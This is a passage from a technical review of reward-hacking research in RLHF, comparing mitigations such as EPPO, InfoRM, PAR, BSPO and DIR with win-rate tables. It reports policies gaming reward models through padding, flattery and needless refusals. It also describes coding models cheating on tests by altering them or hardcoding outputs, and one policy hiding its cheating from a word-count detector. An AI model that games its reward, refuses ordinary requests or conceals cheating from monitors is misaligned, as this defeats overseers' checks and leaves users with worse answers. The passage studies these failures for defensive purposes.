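Miao and colleagues also interpret EPPO as a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, as measured by entropy. They assume that the prompt fully determines the answer. If so, the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the answers, and the theorem's bound also applies to entropy.

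But during training the policy samples tokens at a temperature of 0.8, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. Entropy regularization encourages this variety, which the argument sets to zero. Keeping an upper bound on entropy high also wouldn't keep entropy itself high. The authors call the link conceptual, and it doesn't explain why EPPO works.

### Results on four models

GPT-4 compared EPPO's answers with those of PPO with a KL penalty. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

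| Base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59 – 11 | 46 – 21 | 51 – 20 | 57 – 18 |
| Llama2-7B | 49 – 22 | 56 – 21 | 41 – 26 | 55 – 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 – 26 | 36 – 34 | 41 – 21 | 49 – 21 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59 – 12 | 46 – 23 | 47 – 17 | 51 – 15 |

EPPO won all 16 comparisons, though the one with Mistral-7B on harmlessness prompts was nearly a tie. A badly chosen KL penalty can't explain the results on Llama3-8B, because the team tried five penalty weights from 0.0001 to 0.5, and even the best one lost to EPPO by 51% to 20% on AlpacaFarm and 57% to 18% on summaries.

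InfoRM was a stronger baseline. On Llama3-8B, EPPO with an ordinary reward model beat PPO with InfoRM by 39% to 25% on AlpacaFarm, with 36% ties, and by 48% to 20% on harmlessness prompts. Combining the two methods beat InfoRM alone by 44% to 22% on AlpacaFarm and by 60% to 15% on harmlessness prompts. The larger gain on harmlessness is consistent with the group's later finding that InfoRM leaves some hacking on safety prompts.

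This paper also includes a human evaluation, which the 2024 InfoRM paper lacked. Two annotators, who did not know which method had produced each answer, preferred EPPO to the KL penalty on Llama3-8B by 49% to 19% on AlpacaFarm and 51% to 20% on summaries. Evaluation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results. This agreement makes it unlikely that EPPO's advantage comes only from a quirk of GPT-4, although the paper doesn't state the number of human comparisons.

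None of the win rates are adjusted for length. In the printed examples about cactus soil and serial killers, EPPO's answer is longer than those from the policies with a KL or length penalty, so some of its advantage may come from the judges' preference for longer text. The serial killer answer also begins with a stray clause about the origins of religious beliefs, though the authors present the answer as a success.

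### A length penalty leaves the refusals

Another baseline penalizes length directly, using a formula from Singhal and colleagues that adds (1 − length/N) × s to the reward, where s is a running average of how much rewards vary within a batch. With N set to 250 for dialogue, 50 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.2 × s.

GPT-4's preference for ordinary PPO over the SFT model fell sharply late in training. The length penalty made training more stable but didn't fully prevent the decline. Miao and colleagues attribute the rest of the decline to exploits that don't depend on length, especially excessive caution.

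They illustrate this with a question about how serial killers got away with murder for so long in the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary PPO refused and then repeated its advice to seek help at great length. The policy with the length penalty also refused, but in a few sentences, so the penalty had shortened the exploit without removing it. With a KL penalty, the policy wrote vaguely about the justice system, while EPPO explained the limits of police work at the time. We can't tell from one example how often this happened, and the paper doesn't report refusal rates.

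The win rates show the same pattern. Against EPPO, the length penalty did better than the KL penalty on summaries and worse on helpfulness prompts, on all four models. On Llama3-8B, EPPO beat the length penalty by 46% to 22% on summaries and 69% to 9% on helpfulness prompts. Hacked summaries are mostly too detailed or copy the original post, so penalizing length addresses much of the problem. In dialogue, a policy has more ways to get a high score from the reward model.

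### Cause of hacking, or a companion of drift

EPPO reduces both energy loss and hacking, but that doesn't establish that one causes the other. The penalty on energy loss may reduce hacking simply by limiting how far the policy drifts, as a KL penalty does. Two tests would help to check this, but the paper doesn't report either: comparing policies that have drifted equally far by KL divergence, and penalizing the norm of a different layer.

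Energy loss is unlikely to cause hacking directly, because all four models rescale the last layer's output to a standard size before turning it into token probabilities. If every number in that output shrank by half, the energy loss would rise but the model would write the same text. This assumes that the team measured the output before the rescaling, as its description of a layer as a transformer block suggests. A smaller norm therefore can't make an answer worse on its own. To do that, training must also change the relative sizes of the numbers, and the norm may shrink as a side effect.

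Energy loss could still be a better warning than KL divergence if it rose with harmful drift but not with useful drift. EPPO's lead over every KL weight partly supports this. Some drift is certainly useful. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), from Beihang University, ByteDance and other Chinese institutions, kept updating a reward model during training and gave it the policy's last-layer hidden states as input. They used RLOO, a training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt.

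On Llama3-8B, Huang and colleagues' method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, and answers became shorter. Yet the policy drifted further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than with ordinary RLOO. A detector that measured only drift would have wrongly flagged the run as reward hacking. Huang and colleagues didn't measure energy loss, but a run like theirs would be a good test of whether it detects hacking or only drift.

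Their results also support the idea that a policy's last layer contains information about quality. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance, the win rate fell to 25.4%, below that of ordinary RLOO. This is evidence for using hidden states in general rather than energy loss specifically, since the reward model could use all the numbers in a hidden state, while energy loss reduces them to their norm.

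As of December 2026, searches had found no test of energy loss or EPPO by another team. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls energy loss a reliable and lightweight signal, but its account relies on the Wuhan paper and adds no experiment. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a KL penalty, InfoRM and several other remedies, but not EPPO.

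### Other detectors that read the policy's activations

Other teams have looked for hacking in the policy's hidden states, usually by training a classifier on labelled examples. Energy loss is easier to use because it needs no labels, but a classifier can combine many features and its accuracy is easier to check.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) of the Technical University of Berlin studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features, to produce the input for a simple classifier. They then tested the classifier on versions of the models whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples.

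On these mixtures, the classifier's F1 score against GPT-4o's judgements was 0.76 to 0.95. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacked answers caught, and 1 is perfect.) These figures may not carry over to a policy that discovers exploits through reinforcement learning, because the models had learned to hack by imitation. The classifier had also learned to tell which version of the model wrote a text, which is not quite the same as recognizing a hacked answer.

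Wilhelm and colleagues found that when the models reasoned step by step, the signal was strongest early in Llama and then faded, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. An average over the whole answer, such as energy loss, could dilute a signal that appears in only part of the text.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore ran a more direct test in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, which was instructed to pass the tests "by any means necessary". GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts individually for cheating, such as altering the tests or writing the expected outputs into the code. Their main measure was AUC, here the probability that the detector scores a cheating attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem.

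Detectors that read only the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.974 to 0.987, while simple features of the finished files reached 0.985. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.997, so the hidden states added some information, but less than their own score might suggest. No comparable figures exist for energy loss. A simple text detector for repetition and refusals would be an obvious alternative to it, since the exploits GPT-4 was used to find are visible in the answer.

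Jiang and colleagues also used the hidden-state detector as a penalty during reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests used cheats. Strong penalties cut this share to between 1% and 5%, but with the weakest penalty, which had a weight of 0.5, it stayed at 81%. Passing the tests earned a reward of 1, and the weakest penalty could remove at most half of that, so a solution flagged for cheating still earned more than an honest solution that failed the tests.

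The choice of penalty signal also mattered. When the penalty came from a detector based on word counts, the policy stopped writing the comments that had revealed its cheating. By step 240, the detector's AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of passing solutions again involved cheating. The hidden-state detector, which was not used in that run's reward, still detected 96% of the cheating.

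## 2025: Limiting the reward's influence, or avoiding learned rewards

A penalty based on a detector works only while the detector can still detect the policy's exploits. In 2025, two Chinese teams proposed remedies that leave the reward model's flaws in place and need no list of exploits. One team limited how much reward an answer can receive, and the other kept the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The AI developer DeepSeek stopped using learned rewards for reasoning tasks and later dropped conventional reward models altogether.

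### A reward with diminishing returns

Reward shaping changes the reward model's score before the policy trains on it, without changing the reward model itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this and proposes a new one, Preference As Reward (PAR). The team came from Fudan University, the Chinese AI company StepFun and the University of California, Berkeley. None of them were in the Fudan group that developed the product of experts method.

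In their PPO runs, the policy's win rate rose with the proxy score and then fell, typically once the score passed about 6. When a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with that of a Las Vegas trip, one hacked policy praised the beaches and resorts at length and gave no prices.

Fu and colleagues argue for capping the reward because very high scores are the least trustworthy and also disturb PPO's critic, the model that predicts how much reward to expect from an unfinished answer. The critic trains on squared errors, so a few huge rewards can dominate its training and cause erratic policy updates.

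The absolute score is also a poor guide, since the reward model gives some prompts high scores whatever the answer. PAR therefore compares the answer with M reference answers that the SFT model wrote to the same prompt:

r_PAR = (1/M) Σ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

With one reference answer, this reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference, according to the reward model. The reward is 0.5 when the two answers score the same, 0.73 when the policy's answer scores 1 point higher, 0.88 at 2 points higher and 0.98 at 4, and it never exceeds 1.

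Suppose padding adds 0.8 to the reward model's score. PAR reduces this gain to 0.19 if the answer scored the same as the reference before padding, and to 0.01 if it was already 4 points ahead. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 subtracts 0.23 when an answer becomes 100 times more likely. That penalty is smaller than the raw gain but larger than either gain under PAR, so padding that would have raised the total reward now lowers it.

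The ceiling also limits how far the policy drifts from the SFT model. The two are identical at the start of training, so the policy's average reward is 0.5 and it can gain at most 0.5. With a KL weight of 0.01, the KL penalty would exceed any possible gain if the policy drifted more than 50 nats. With a weight of 0.1, the limit is 5 nats. The raw score has no known ceiling, so the KL penalty alone sets no such limit.

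However, PAR doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. Its sigmoid always rises, so if the reward model scores a padded answer above a concise one, PAR does too. PAR also gives less reward for real improvements once an answer scores well above the reference. Fu and colleagues note that most forms of shaping would make no difference to online DPO, a training method in which the reward model only picks the better of two answers.

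### What PAR prevented

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass through the training data.

| Method | How it changes the reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 50.0% | 899 |
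| Ordinary PPO | No change | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| ODIN | Learns length separately and discards that part | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Reg | Discourages large scores in reward model training | 0.0% | 1,868 |
| Meanstd | Rescales by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Clip | Cuts off scores over one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
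| Minmax | Rescales by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| LSC | Takes the log of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| PAR | Takes a sigmoid of the lead over reference answers | 70.8% | 1,207 |

PAR came first, beating Minmax by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction. The paper's summary overstates this lead as at least 5 points. More surprisingly, ODIN's policy wrote the longest answers, even though ODIN works much like Fudan's product of experts.

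Win rates near zero mean that the policies had broken down completely. Fu and colleagues had tuned the training so that the proxy score kept growing, which makes hacking likely, and few developers would keep training such a broken policy. When they instead picked the best checkpoint from each run, ordinary PPO reached 70.5%, ODIN 69.0% and LSC 72.2%. PAR's final policy was therefore about as good as an ordinary one stopped at the right moment, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't raise peak performance. Its advantage is that developers have less need of an outside judge to decide when to stop training.

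When the team doubled the length of training, PAR's win rate stayed high during the second pass through the data, while Minmax and WARM declined. In the paper's appendix, the team concludes only that PAR delays hacking and leaves more time to stop training.

The other experiments mostly support the reasoning behind PAR. Using the uncapped lead over the reference answers as the reward did much worse. With a function that starts slowly and speeds up, the model learned less at first and hacked the reward later. Steeper sigmoids and similar functions did about as well as the standard sigmoid, and a single reference answer worked as well as ten.

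LSC fits the explanation less well, because it also flattens high scores and measures them against reference answers. Two differences may account for its decline. It measures from the 85th percentile of the reference scores, so the flattening starts later, and it has no lower limit, so a very bad answer can still produce an extreme reward. Clip has limits on both sides, but they move with the running average and rise as the policy hacks the reward.

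PAR's ceiling may be too high. The reward model's predicted preference for the policy over the reference matched the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8. At that point the sigmoid is still 64% as steep as at the start, so the reward still substantially favors moving the policy into the unreliable range. Fu and colleagues did not explore other ceilings.

### Smaller gains with a newer training algorithm

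The benefit depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed, has no critic. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division largely undoes PAR's flattening. Suppose three answers score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. Without PAR, the best answer gets a normalized reward of 1.22. With PAR, the three rewards fall within a range of less than 0.02, but the best answer still gets 1.00 after normalization.

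PPO in these experiments also rescales its updates, but across a whole batch and after subtracting the KL penalty. When PAR flattens the reward in PPO, the penalty has relatively more influence.

On HH-RLHF with Llama3.1-8B, ordinary GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as its proxy score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate ended at about 62%, so PAR reduced the hacking but did not stop it. With Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary GRPO was stable and ended at about 84%, slightly above the 81% with PAR. PAR made little difference to PPO on that model either. Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to reward shaping.

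Direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no reward model, did better than both versions of GRPO on Llama, reaching about 74%. DPO trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It also had the best final win rate on Gemma2-9B, but GRPO did better than DPO on Qwen, so dropping the reward model is not always the better choice.

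### Staying within the reward model's data

PAR discounts high scores for all answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead tried to identify answers that the reward model cannot judge reliably. The team, from Zhejiang University, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, added a second output to the reward model and trained it to predict the next token in the answers from the preference data. This output estimates how likely a token is to appear in such answers.

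Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), then changes the values that PPO's critic learns:

Q(s, a) = the usual estimate of future reward, if p_data(a | s) > 0

Q(s, a) = the lowest possible value, otherwise

Here s is the prompt and the answer so far, a is the next token, and p_data is the probability that the new output assigns to a. A policy can no longer get a high reward once it uses a token outside the data distribution, so it learns to avoid such tokens. It can otherwise move any distance from the SFT model, which a KL penalty would discourage.

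To test this idea, Dai and colleagues collected answers from RLHF runs and paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs whose answers contained only familiar tokens, and on 58.1% of pairs with unfamiliar ones. Length may explain part of this gap. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unfamiliar, a 100-token answer would have a 10% chance of containing an unfamiliar token, and a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance. The group with unfamiliar tokens would then include more long answers, which reward models tend to score inaccurately.

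The simulation used a gold model built on Llama3-8B, three proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B as the policy. With every proxy, BSPO's gold score rose throughout training and ended above those of five baselines, including a KL penalty and two ensembles of four reward models. Most of the baselines overoptimized. BSPO's gold score also kept rising at KL distances where the scores of policies with a KL penalty had already begun to fall. Gao and colleagues had found that the gold score depended only on the KL distance, but this result suggests that the direction in which the policy drifts matters too.

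The paper proves that BSPO converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only familiar tokens. The proof relies on some tokens having a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so in practice the method needs a cutoff, and its results may depend on where the developer sets it.

A familiar token can also be part of a bad answer. The false biography of Zou Kai that Fudan's reward model overrated would probably pass BSPO's check, since dates and place names are common in such text. Padding would probably pass too, if the preference data contains padded answers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model, and they cite the InfoRM paper for the case where it has learned the wrong preferences. The two methods could be combined, with InfoRM addressing errors inside the training data and BSPO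 keeping the policy from leaving that data. IBL, the Wuhan group's later penalty, has a similar purpose to BSPO but measures distance for the whole answer.

### What Chinese developers chose

In 2024, the Shanghai AI Laboratory still relied on a learned reward. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a conditional reward model, which is given a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each kind of preference, so that one model could replace several. The stated aim was to reconcile conflicting preferences. The design could also help reduce needless refusals like those in the Wuhan experiments, because the model wouldn't have to apply a preference learned from harmful requests to a harmless question about chinchillas.

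According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned rewards wherever it could, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running code against test cases. It used a reward model for other tasks, including creative writing. The model's training data included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself, which, according to the report, helped reduce the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

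A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described R1-Zero, a version trained for reasoning without a neural reward model. Its reward added a score for accuracy to a score for using the required format. DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models because it had seen them being hacked during large-scale reinforcement learning. That observation from a major developer suggests the problem isn't confined to the small models in academic experiments.

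The V3 report calls rule-based checks resistant to manipulation, but *HACKTRACE* describes programs that passed such checks by cheating. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) is also about hacking under automatically checked rewards. Rules remove the incentive to pad an answer or flatter a judge, but the policy can still exploit whatever the rules fail to check.

Developers also can't grade essays with rules, so they have turned to language models that grade answers against written criteria, known as rubrics. Moonshot AI's 2025 report, *Kimi K2*, describes reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. According to a summary of the report, the model judges its own writing by producing several answers to a prompt, then acting as a critic that compares them in pairs against rubrics, some of them written by people. Moonshot kept updating this critic during training, using tasks whose answers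 could be checked, which should help keep its judgement tied to external evidence.

DeepSeek has since adopted a similar approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that the company no longer uses conventional reward models, which output a single number and need extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model, using a rubric to reason about an answer before grading it. Reinforcement learning jointly improves how it writes answers and how it judges them. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says they required only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but the report's account of the method includes no test for reward hacking.

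Such a test would be useful because a model that grades its own answers may miss its own mistakes. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that language models favor their own answers. Models can also exploit rubrics, especially when the grader is weak, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy for hacking in rubric-based training.

DeepSeek-V4 has three modes that differ in how long the model reasons, and DeepSeek trained each with its own length penalty and context window. The report also describes a length bias caused by interruptions rather than by the reward. Training jobs on a shared cluster are often interrupted, and long answers are more likely to be unfinished when that happens. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being interrupted, about 90% of 1,000-token answers would finish without interruption, but only about 14% of 20,000-token answers would. Restarting interrupted answers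 from scratch would skew the training data toward short ones, so DeepSeek saves every token and resumes each answer where it stopped.

*DeepSeek-V4* does not mention product of experts, InfoRM or EPPO in its account of post-training. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek did not try them, since technical reports omit much. But product of experts and InfoRM are both ways of building a conventional reward model, which DeepSeek has abandoned, so neither would fit its current method without major changes. EPPO might fit more easily, because its penalty works with any kind of reward.

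## 2025: Other teams retest the Fudan and Wuhan reward models

Most of the results for product of experts (PoE), InfoRM and EPPO come from the teams that invented them. A retest by a team that shares no authors with the inventors is better evidence, but researchers usually rerun an older method as a baseline for a new one, and they have more reason to tune the new one carefully. A good result for the older method is therefore more convincing than a bad one, which may only reflect poor settings.

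By this standard, the Wuhan group's comparisons of InfoRM with its own later methods don't count. A Fudan test of InfoRM would not automatically count either, because InfoRM has a coauthor at Fudan.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a December 2025 paper that later appeared at ICLR 2026, contains the most detailed retest. Its authors come from Alibaba's Qwen application team, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, and none of them worked on PoE or InfoRM. They used both as baselines for their method, Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward Models (DIR).

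### Penalizing a bias by name

The Alibaba team objects that InfoRM limits the total amount of information in its code but puts no constraint on any particular bias, so it can't guarantee that a given bias will disappear. InfoRM's loss bears this out, since it keeps any feature that predicts the labels well enough. DIR instead requires the developer to name a bias and label it in every training pair. For length, the label b records whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The objective is to maximize

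I(prediction; prompt and answers) − λ I(prediction; b)

where the prediction is the reward model's choice between the two answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As in InfoRM, the first term becomes the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For the second term, the team uses the fact that a reward model computes its scores from its last hidden states, so its prediction can't contain more information about b than those hidden states do. A small classifier, q, tries to guess b from Δh, the hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss to be minimized is then

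L = −E log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) + λ ( E log q(b | Δh) − E log q(b′ | Δh) )

where b′ is the label of a randomly chosen pair. The part in the last brackets is large when the classifier finds a pair's true label much more probable than a random one. Suppose the labels are evenly split, and the classifier is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time. The penalty is then 0.42 nats, safely above the 0.19 nats that such guesses really contain. If the classifier can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero.

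*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* prints this penalty with the opposite sign, which would encourage the model to encode the bias. This is presumably a misprint, because length and reward became less correlated as λ rose. A more practical risk is that the classifier, which trains alongside the reward model, falls behind and underestimates the bias. The reward model could then keep some of the bias without being penalized.

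If Δh contained no information about b, the reward model would be equally accurate whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Length and reward could still be related. If people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs and the model was right 70% of the time in both cases, it would score the longer answer higher in 53% of pairs. This seems a reasonable target, since longer answers are sometimes better.

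### Length and reward on RM-Bench

The team trained several reward models from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 80,000 comparisons released by the AI company Skywork. It then used them to score answers from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and measured the Pearson correlation between an answer's score and its length. This correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

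The correlation was 0.533 for the ordinary reward model, 0.516 for PoE and 0.468 for DIR. The comparison did not include InfoRM. PoE lowered the correlation by only about 3%. Fudan had reported larger drops with all three of its starting models, though the drop with LLaMA was also small.

The PoE result may not reflect Fudan's method. The Alibaba team describes PoE as an extra output that predicts a length score, whereas Fudan trained a separate small model on noisy text. If the Alibaba team implemented what it described, it tested something closer to ODIN, a later method from a US-led team.

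Even DIR left most of the correlation in place. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered it only to 0.406, and accuracy on RewardBench, another reward model benchmark, fell from 92.0% to 87.0%. Much of the remaining correlation may not be bias, because the measurement pools answers to different prompts, and some kinds of question may have both longer answers and higher scores.

The ordinary model's high correlation with length is surprising because the preferred texts in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens versus 707 including the prompt. The team concludes that ordinary training can produce a preference for length even when the data doesn't favor longer texts. But the preference may have been there from the start, because Llama3.1-8B-Instruct had already gone through RLHF.

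### What PPO did to the answers

To test whether a lower correlation improves the policy, the Alibaba team ran PPO on 20,000 English instructions, starting from two policies, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and an SFT model based on Llama3-8B. The ordinary reward model in these runs was Skywork's public one, not the one the team had trained, so differences between Skywork and the other reward models may partly reflect how each was trained.

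Each cell in the table gives the figure for the SFT policy first, then the Instruct policy. Answer length is in tokens on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The ArenaHard and MT-Bench columns give win rates against the policy before PPO, which would score 50% against itself. The AlpacaEval column gives length-controlled win rates against a GPT-4 model.

| Reward model | Answer length | ArenaHard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
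|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 416 / 754 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | – |
| Skywork | 401 / 692 | 49.3 / 51.0 | 49.4 / 51.3 | 3.9 / 13.2 |
| PoE | 367 / 676 | 46.7 / 51.2 | 48.8 / 51.3 | 3.3 / 11.4 |
| InfoRM | 352 / 691 | 40.2 / 51.7 | 46.9 / 51.9 | 3.7 / 11.0 |
| DIR | 360 / 679 | 51.9 / 54.3 | 56.3 / 56.9 | 5.5 / 19.7 |

PPO with the Skywork model made answers shorter, even though that model's scores had a correlation of 0.498 with length on RM-Bench. Fudan had reported that PoE's main benefit was preventing growth in length, but here there was no growth to prevent. PoE made answers 8% shorter than Skywork did on the SFT policy and 2% shorter on the Instruct policy. InfoRM made them 12% shorter than Skywork did on the SFT policy and did not change their length on the Instruct policy.

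PoE's shorter answers scored level with or slightly below Skywork's in every quality comparison except ArenaHard with the Instruct policy, where PoE led by 0.2 points. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. MT-Bench, for example, has 80 two-part questions, so even 160 separate verdicts would leave a standard error of about 4 points.

InfoRM's 40.2% on ArenaHard is too low to be chance, since the benchmark has 500 prompts and the standard error is about 2 points. PPO with InfoRM made the SFT policy worse. The bottleneck may have been too tight, discarding useful features along with length. In the Wuhan group's own tests, InfoRM's win rates depended on the bottleneck's strength, β. On the Instruct policy, InfoRM did about as well as Skywork.

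The AlpacaEval results are no evidence that either method made the policy's wins less dependent on length. On the Instruct policy, correcting for length cut PoE's win rate from 26.6% to 11.4% and InfoRM's from 25.2% to 11.0%. Skywork's fell by about the same proportion, from 29.4% to 13.2%. The results don't include the policy before PPO, so they can't show whether any of these runs improved on it.

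DIR had the highest win rates throughout. On ArenaHard, the judge was Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B, which was instructed to value concise answers. DIR's and PoE's answers were almost equally long, so that instruction can't explain DIR's lead over PoE. More careful tuning might explain some of the lead, since the team tried seven values of λ for DIR.

### One benchmark behind most of the gain

The same policies were also scored on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The Instruct policy averaged 62.8% before PPO. After PPO, it averaged 63.3% with Skywork, 63.1% with PoE, 62.8% with InfoRM and 66.2% with DIR.

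More than three quarters of DIR's gain came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions on which accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts. The policy may have learned to phrase its answers in a form that the test accepts. On the other eight tests, the average score was 66.6% before PPO and, after it, 65.1% with Skywork, 65.0% with PoE, 66.8% with InfoRM and 67.5% with DIR. Skywork and PoE thus lowered this average by about 1.5 points, while InfoRM did no harm.

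With the SFT policy, the two older methods ranked in the opposite order. PoE raised the policy's average across nine tests from 55.7% to 57.9%, Skywork raised it to 56.9%, and InfoRM lowered it to 55.3%.

### A planted phrase of flattery

InfoRM did better when the team tested the reward model directly on a bias other than length. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers in HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. They altered 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs and put the phrase on the preferred answer 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. For the hardest test, they put the phrase on the worse answer and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one.

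InfoRM was more accurate on this test than an ordinary reward model in all nine settings, by 2.7 points on average. DIR beat InfoRM in eight of the nine, by an average of 1.7 points, but it had the advantage of a label identifying the phrase. InfoRM improved on the ordinary model without any information about which feature was suspect, which is good independent support for the Wuhan group's claim that a bottleneck can reduce biases nobody has listed.

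But InfoRM still depended on the phrase. With 80% of pairs altered, its accuracy was 91.9% when the phrase had usually marked the worse answer in training and 84.0% when it had usually marked the better one. A reward model that did not use the phrase would have been about equally accurate in both cases. The drop was 7.9 points for InfoRM, 11.0 for the ordinary model and 6.0 for DIR. Some remaining dependence is expected, because by the simple threshold for InfoRM's loss, a bottleneck with β at 0.1 would keep a feature that marks the better answer 70% of the time.

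The team left PoE out of this test because PoE targets length. It also left both older methods out of a test on formatting, in which about 2% of the training pairs contained identical text, with the bold or list version wrongly labeled as better. These pairs led an ordinary reward model to choose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought both figures close to 50%, but so did deleting the mislabeled pairs.

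Deleting them also lowered the ordinary model's scores on all four parts of RewardBench, by 4 to 8 points. That is a surprisingly large loss from removing 2% of the data, all of it wrong. This may mean that results vary a lot between training runs, in which case some of the smaller differences between methods could also be noise.

### Removing two biases at once

DIR can penalize several biases at once by adding a classifier for each. The team tested this with length and flattery on HelpSteer3, where a flattering phrase appeared in 40% of pairs, usually in the preferred answer. Total accuracy on RM-Bench was 67.3% for the ordinary model, 68.4% with the length penalty alone and 70.0% with both penalties.

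The best model overall was also the least accurate on RM-Bench's easy subset, where it scored 88.0% against the ordinary model's 89.0%. In that subset the correct answer is also the longer or more heavily formatted one, so a model biased toward length or formatting gets many pairs right because of that bias. In the hard subset the correct answer is the shorter or plainer one, and accuracy rose from 39.9% to 46.9%. That gain justifies the small loss on easy pairs, though the model still did worse than chance on the hard ones.

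Each penalty also weakened the other's effect. The correlation between length and reward was 0.424 with the length penalty alone and 0.445 with both. On the hardest flattery test, accuracy was 88.6% with the flattery penalty alone and 84.4% with both, compared with 82.6% for the ordinary model. The team calls this a controlled trade-off, and both biases were still smaller than in the ordinary model. Running the length-only model on the flattery test would show whether removing one bias had strengthened the other.

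### Fitting the shape of length bias

Most methods that target length reduce its linear correlation with reward, which can leave a nonlinear relation in place. For example, if answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the linear correlation is zero, but a policy could still score higher by always writing 200 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM, their bias-fitting reward model, to capture such curves. A small network that takes only an answer's length as input fits a curve to the scores of an ordinary reward model. The reward model then trains on its usual loss plus a penalty equal to the absolute correlation between its scores and the curve. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the curve can follow the bias as it changes.

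The curve includes any reward that longer answers earn by being better, so the penalty discourages those answers too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not be independent of length. In their tests with Gemma2-9B, removing the curve raised the reward model's overall accuracy by 0.9 points. Accuracy fell by 12 points where people preferred the longer answer and rose by 19 points where they preferred the shorter one.

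They cite PoE but did not rerun it. Their main baseline was ODIN, whose reward model has two outputs, or heads. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other not to, and only the second is used as the reward.

Zhao and colleagues had an SFT model write eight answers to a prompt and had each reward model pick one. ODIN picked fewer very long answers than an ordinary reward model, but its choices shifted mostly toward medium lengths rather than short ones, as expected from a method that removes only the linear part of the bias. On Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN's choices averaged 115 tokens and FiMi-RM's averaged 125. FiMi-RM picked more short answers than ODIN despite its higher average, so it must also have picked more long ones, which gave its choices a wider range of lengths.

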